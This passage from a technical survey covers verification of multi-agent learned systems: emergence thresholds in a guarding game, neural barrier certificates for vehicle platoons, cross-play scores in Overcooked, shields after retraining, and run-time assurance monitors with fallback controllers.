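Those agents follow hand-written rules. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends the approach to agents that use a neural network for perception and ordinary program code to determine which actions they may then take.

Kouvaros and colleagues test this on a game in which a colony needs at least one guard at every step. An agent loses 2 health points when it guards. When it rests, it gains 1 point if another agent is guarding and loses 3 if none is. Agents start with 3 points, can have at most 4, and die at 0. A small network determines from an agent's health whether it volunteers. A volunteer may guard or rest, and the others can only rest. The network was trained in a colony of four, so verifying other sizes also tests whether the behaviour carries over to colonies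 it never trained in.

The proof works because agents react to which actions occurred, not to how many agents took them. An extra agent that copies an existing one therefore makes no difference to the rest, so the verifier can keep a few ordinary agents and replace all the others with a single abstract agent that records only which conditions occur among them. With five possible health levels, there are 31 non-empty combinations of levels, however large the colony is.

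Specifications use a bounded logic, which covers a fixed number of steps $k$. Two examples are

$$\forall v_1, v_2:\ EX^k(\text{alive}_{v_1} \wedge \text{alive}_{v_2}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall v_1, v_2:\ AX^k(\text{alive}_{v_1} \wedge \text{alive}_{v_2}).$$

The first requires that, for any two agents, at least one possible run leaves both alive after $k$ steps. The second requires this of every possible run.

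Some properties hold only once a team is large enough. The smallest size from which a property always holds is its emergence threshold. For the first formula, the threshold was two agents at $k=2$ and three agents at $k=3$, 4 and 5. The rules of the game explain why. Two agents can each guard once, which leaves both with 2 points, and then the next one to guard dies. Three agents that take turns can have the following health:

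$$(3,3,3) \to (1,4,4) \to (2,2,4) \to (3,3,2) \to (1,4,3) \to (2,2,4)$$

The last state has occurred before, so the rotation could continue forever if agents volunteer whenever they have 3 or 4 points.

This threshold only shows that survival is possible. A safety argument depends on the second formula, which fails after a single step for colonies of every size because all the volunteers might rest and lose their 3 points. Adding agents can't fix this, but a role or contract that obliges one volunteer to guard could.

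The method saves a lot of work but has limits. Checking an ordinary colony of six timed out after an hour at four and five steps, and the abstract version timed out at three and six. Agents must be copies of one template, and the surroundings can't react to the number of agents, so the method can't model a lift that breaks under three robots but not two.

### Reusing a certificate in a longer platoon

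For vehicles in continuous motion, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, train barrier functions that depend on nearby vehicles. Vehicle $i$ has a function $h_i$ that is at least zero when it is safe, and its controller must satisfy

$$\dot h_i \;\ge\; \sum_{j} \mu_{ij}\, h_j,$$

where the sum covers the vehicle and its current neighbours, and $\mu_{ij} \ge 0$ for each neighbour. When $h_i$ reaches zero while the neighbours are safe, the right-hand side is at least zero, so $h_i$ can't fall any further.

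Training and verification took about 37 minutes for a platoon of three and two hours for a platoon of six, but timed out for platoons of 30 and 300. Zhou and colleagues therefore reuse the controllers and certificates from the platoon of three for the larger ones, without verifying them again.

The transfer theorem, at least as printed, doesn't allow a certificate to move from a platoon of three vehicles to a platoon of thirty. It requires each vehicle in the new system to be matched to a different vehicle in the verified one, so the new system can't be larger. Reuse in a longer platoon is still plausible if all vehicles run the same controller and each reacts to a few neighbours, because every new vehicle then faces a local situation that the verifier has already covered. But justifying that reuse would take a theorem that allows many vehicles to correspond to the same verified one.

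### When a partner is replaced

Agents that train together often do badly with other partners. Researchers measure this with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. The runs may be identical except for their random seed.

The table gives average scores in two versions of *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver meals. The rows for the original game come from *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), and the other rows come from *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026). Each version's scores are for a single kitchen layout.

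| Policies | With own partner | With a partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Original game, standard training | 163 | 59 |
| Original game, more varied starting states | 184 | 140 |
| New version, standard training | 172 | 36 |
| New version, programs written by GPT-6 Astra | 198 | 191 |
| New version, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | 196 |

Gessler and colleagues found that most of the gap in the original game came from unfamiliar situations. A new partner moves a little differently or puts a plate on another counter, and the trained agent gets stuck. They collected situations that arose when they mixed agents, then started training episodes from those situations. Each agent still trained only with its own partner, but cross-play improved greatly. The method helps less when agents know different things and have to signal to each other. On one layout of the new version, agents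 trained this way scored 156 with their own partner and −17 with others.

Training with more varied partners also helps. *Assistax* (2025), a benchmark for robots that assist people, trained a robot with five simulated people and tested it with 625 others. The robot performed significantly worse with the new people, almost entirely because it adapted poorly to their preferences. Training with more people reduced the gap considerably.

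The last two rows of the table cover a recent development. Chirra and colleagues gave each language model up to two hours to write a policy as ordinary program code, which then ran without the model. The programs mostly worked well together, even when different models had written them, though those written by weaker models did worse. The scores measure teamwork, not safety, and the researchers warn against treating their results as evidence of safe coordination with people.

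One of their experiments bears on promises between agents. In the card game Hanabi, players give each other hints and often agree beforehand what the hints mean. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.9 points when paired with a bot that follows a published set of conventions. When the model received the conventions in writing, its programs averaged 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot averages with a copy of itself. A convention that exists only in two networks' weights is lost when one of them leaves. Writing it down lets a newcomer adopt it.

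The safety proof for a contract between shielded agents assumes that every agent runs its shield, so it no longer holds if a replacement arrives without one. For example, the two robots that share responsibility for staying 1 metre apart may approach each other at a combined 0.75 metres per second when the distance between them is 2 metres. If a new partner ignores its share of this limit and approaches at 1 metre per second, the other robot has to back away at 0.25 metres per second to keep their combined speed within the limit. By the time they are 1 metre apart, it has to back away at 1 metre per second, which may be impossible if there is a wall behind it. Operators can avoid this by refusing to admit a robot until it runs the shield, or by treating an unshielded robot as part of the environment and recomputing the others' shields for the worst it could do.

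### When a policy is retrained

Retraining changes the weights, so any proof about the old weights lapses. How much work this causes depends on the kind of evidence.

| Evidence for the old team | What to do after retraining one agent |
|---|---|
| Proof about the networks | Repeat every calculation that includes the changed network |
| Proof about decision trees | Distil that agent again, measure fidelity and rerun the model checker |
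| Estimate from simulated runs | Draw a new sample |
| Shield, role filter or contract that covers every permitted action | Nothing for safety, but test progress and reward again |
| Checked message protocol for language models | Nothing for the protocol, but test again how well agents follow it |

Splitting a proof into parts reduces how much must be rechecked when one agent changes. If a team of ten is checked in pairs, each agent belongs to 9 of the 45 pairs. Dong and colleagues needed at most 320 seconds per pair. At that rate, rechecking the nine pairs takes 48 minutes, instead of the four hours needed for all 45.

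A small change may not require a new proof if the old one left a safety margin. Suppose a verifier has proved that two approaching robots are at least 0.2 metres apart after one second, and the specification requires 0.1. If it can also prove that retraining raised neither robot's speed by more than 0.04 metres per second, the gap is at least 0.12 metres. This argument gets weaker over longer runs, since small differences can take the robots to states that the old proof did not cover.

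Developers can also make verification part of retraining. When the verifier used by Zhou and colleagues finds a state that violates a certificate, their software creates 20 slightly altered copies of that state, adds them to the training data, retrains the controllers and certificates, and verifies them again. It repeats this for up to 100 rounds, ending with either a proof about the new weights or no proof.

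A shield's safety proof does not depend on the agents' weights, so the safety guarantee still holds when the weights change. That makes a shield the most practical option for agents that keep learning while they work. The guarantee holds only while the set of actions, the model of the world and the specification stay the same. If an update raises a robot's top speed, for example, someone has to compute a new shield.

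Even with a shield, retraining one member can ruin the team's performance. A policy trained from a new random seed is effectively one that its old teammates have never trained with, and the scores above show how poorly such teams can perform. Developers should therefore test the new policy with the teammates it will have, or retrain the whole team together.

### When the world departs from the model

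Garg and colleagues list known dynamics as a requirement for both shields and learned certificates. The dynamics describe how the robots move, which could change if the floor changes after the proof is finished.

One remedy is to make the proof allow for some error in the model. Zhou and colleagues require their inequalities to hold with a margin that grows with the length of a time step and the largest error in their learned model of the vehicles' motion. The proof then covers any motion that stays within that error. However, they measured the error on a grid of sampled states, and it could be larger between the grid points.

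A monitor can also check an error limit of this kind at each step by comparing a vehicle's actual position with the position the model predicted. Other assumptions are equally easy to monitor. For example, a monitor can check that a message arrived on time, that the team is still in the set of states the proof covers, and that the last transition was one the model allows.

When an assumption fails, the monitor hands control to a fallback controller that is simple enough to verify, such as one that brakes and stays put. Engineers call this run-time assurance or the Simplex architecture. The fallback needs its own proof, which must not rely on the assumption that failed.

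Timing is the hard part. A robot with speed $v$, reaction time $\tau$ and deceleration $b$ stops within

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

A robot moving at 2 metres per second with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds needs 1.2 metres to stop on a dry floor that allows a deceleration of 2 m/s², and 2.2 metres on a wet floor that allows only 1 m/s². If the monitor hands over to the fallback at 1.2 metres and the robot detects the wet floor only when it brakes, it has a metre too little to stop in. The designers have to set the handover distance for the worst floor on which the fallback should work, or find a way to detect a wet floor earlier.

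In a team, one agent's fallback also changes its teammates' surroundings, which can break their guarantees. Suppose each car in a platoon keeps a distance that is safe as long as the car ahead brakes at no more than 4 m/s². Stopping at that rate from 20 metres per second takes 50 metres. If the car ahead switches to a fallback that brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres, and if the car behind can only brake at 4 m/s², it needs 25 metres more than its proof allowed for. A fallback must therefore stay within the limits that the other agents' guarantees assume, or the whole team must switch together.

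Monitors take much longer to check probabilities. In the earlier example of a team that crosses a room with a 0.4% risk of damage per crossing, no single accident shows that the figure is wrong. If the true risk were 0.6%, a standard statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 7,100 crossings to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The team would have about 43 accidents in that time.

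Developers can also prepare for failures of the policy itself. Marzari and colleagues describe methods that map the inputs on which a network chooses an unsafe action, and suggest using the maps to guide retraining or build recovery mechanisms. On one aircraft collision-avoidance task, computing an exact map took 6,352 seconds, while a probabilistic method found 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds. A fallback that took over only in the region found by the probabilistic method would miss the remaining 9.5%. To support a guarantee, the map has to contain every unsafe input, even if it also includes some safe ones. Existing methods that do this don't scale well to large policies.

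### Evidence about real fleets

The proofs about trained teams described so far concern games, grid worlds and simulated robots, not warehouse robots, drones or vehicles in commercial service. Zhou and colleagues leave real hardware, communication delays and disturbances from the surroundings to future work. Farooq and Iqbal wrote in 2026 that learned team policies lack the formal guarantees required for drone swarms and fleets of autonomous vehicles. Marzari and colleagues call the lack of rigorous guarantees a major barrier to deploying reinforcement learning in safety-critical areas and say shields have mostly been demonstrated in small, discrete environments. Operators may have unpublished evidence, but outsiders can't check it.

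The aviation standard ASTM F3269 suits learned components better than a requirement to prove properties of their weights would. It describes how to bound the behaviour of an aircraft function that is too complex to assure by conventional means, using a monitor and a switch to a recovery function. Most of what must be proved then concerns those simpler parts. The standard covers functions within an aircraft, so a fleet operator who followed it for each drone would still have to show that the drones' recovery manoeuvres are safe together. For example, two drones that both climb to avoid each other may still collide, even though each has carried out its own recovery correctly.
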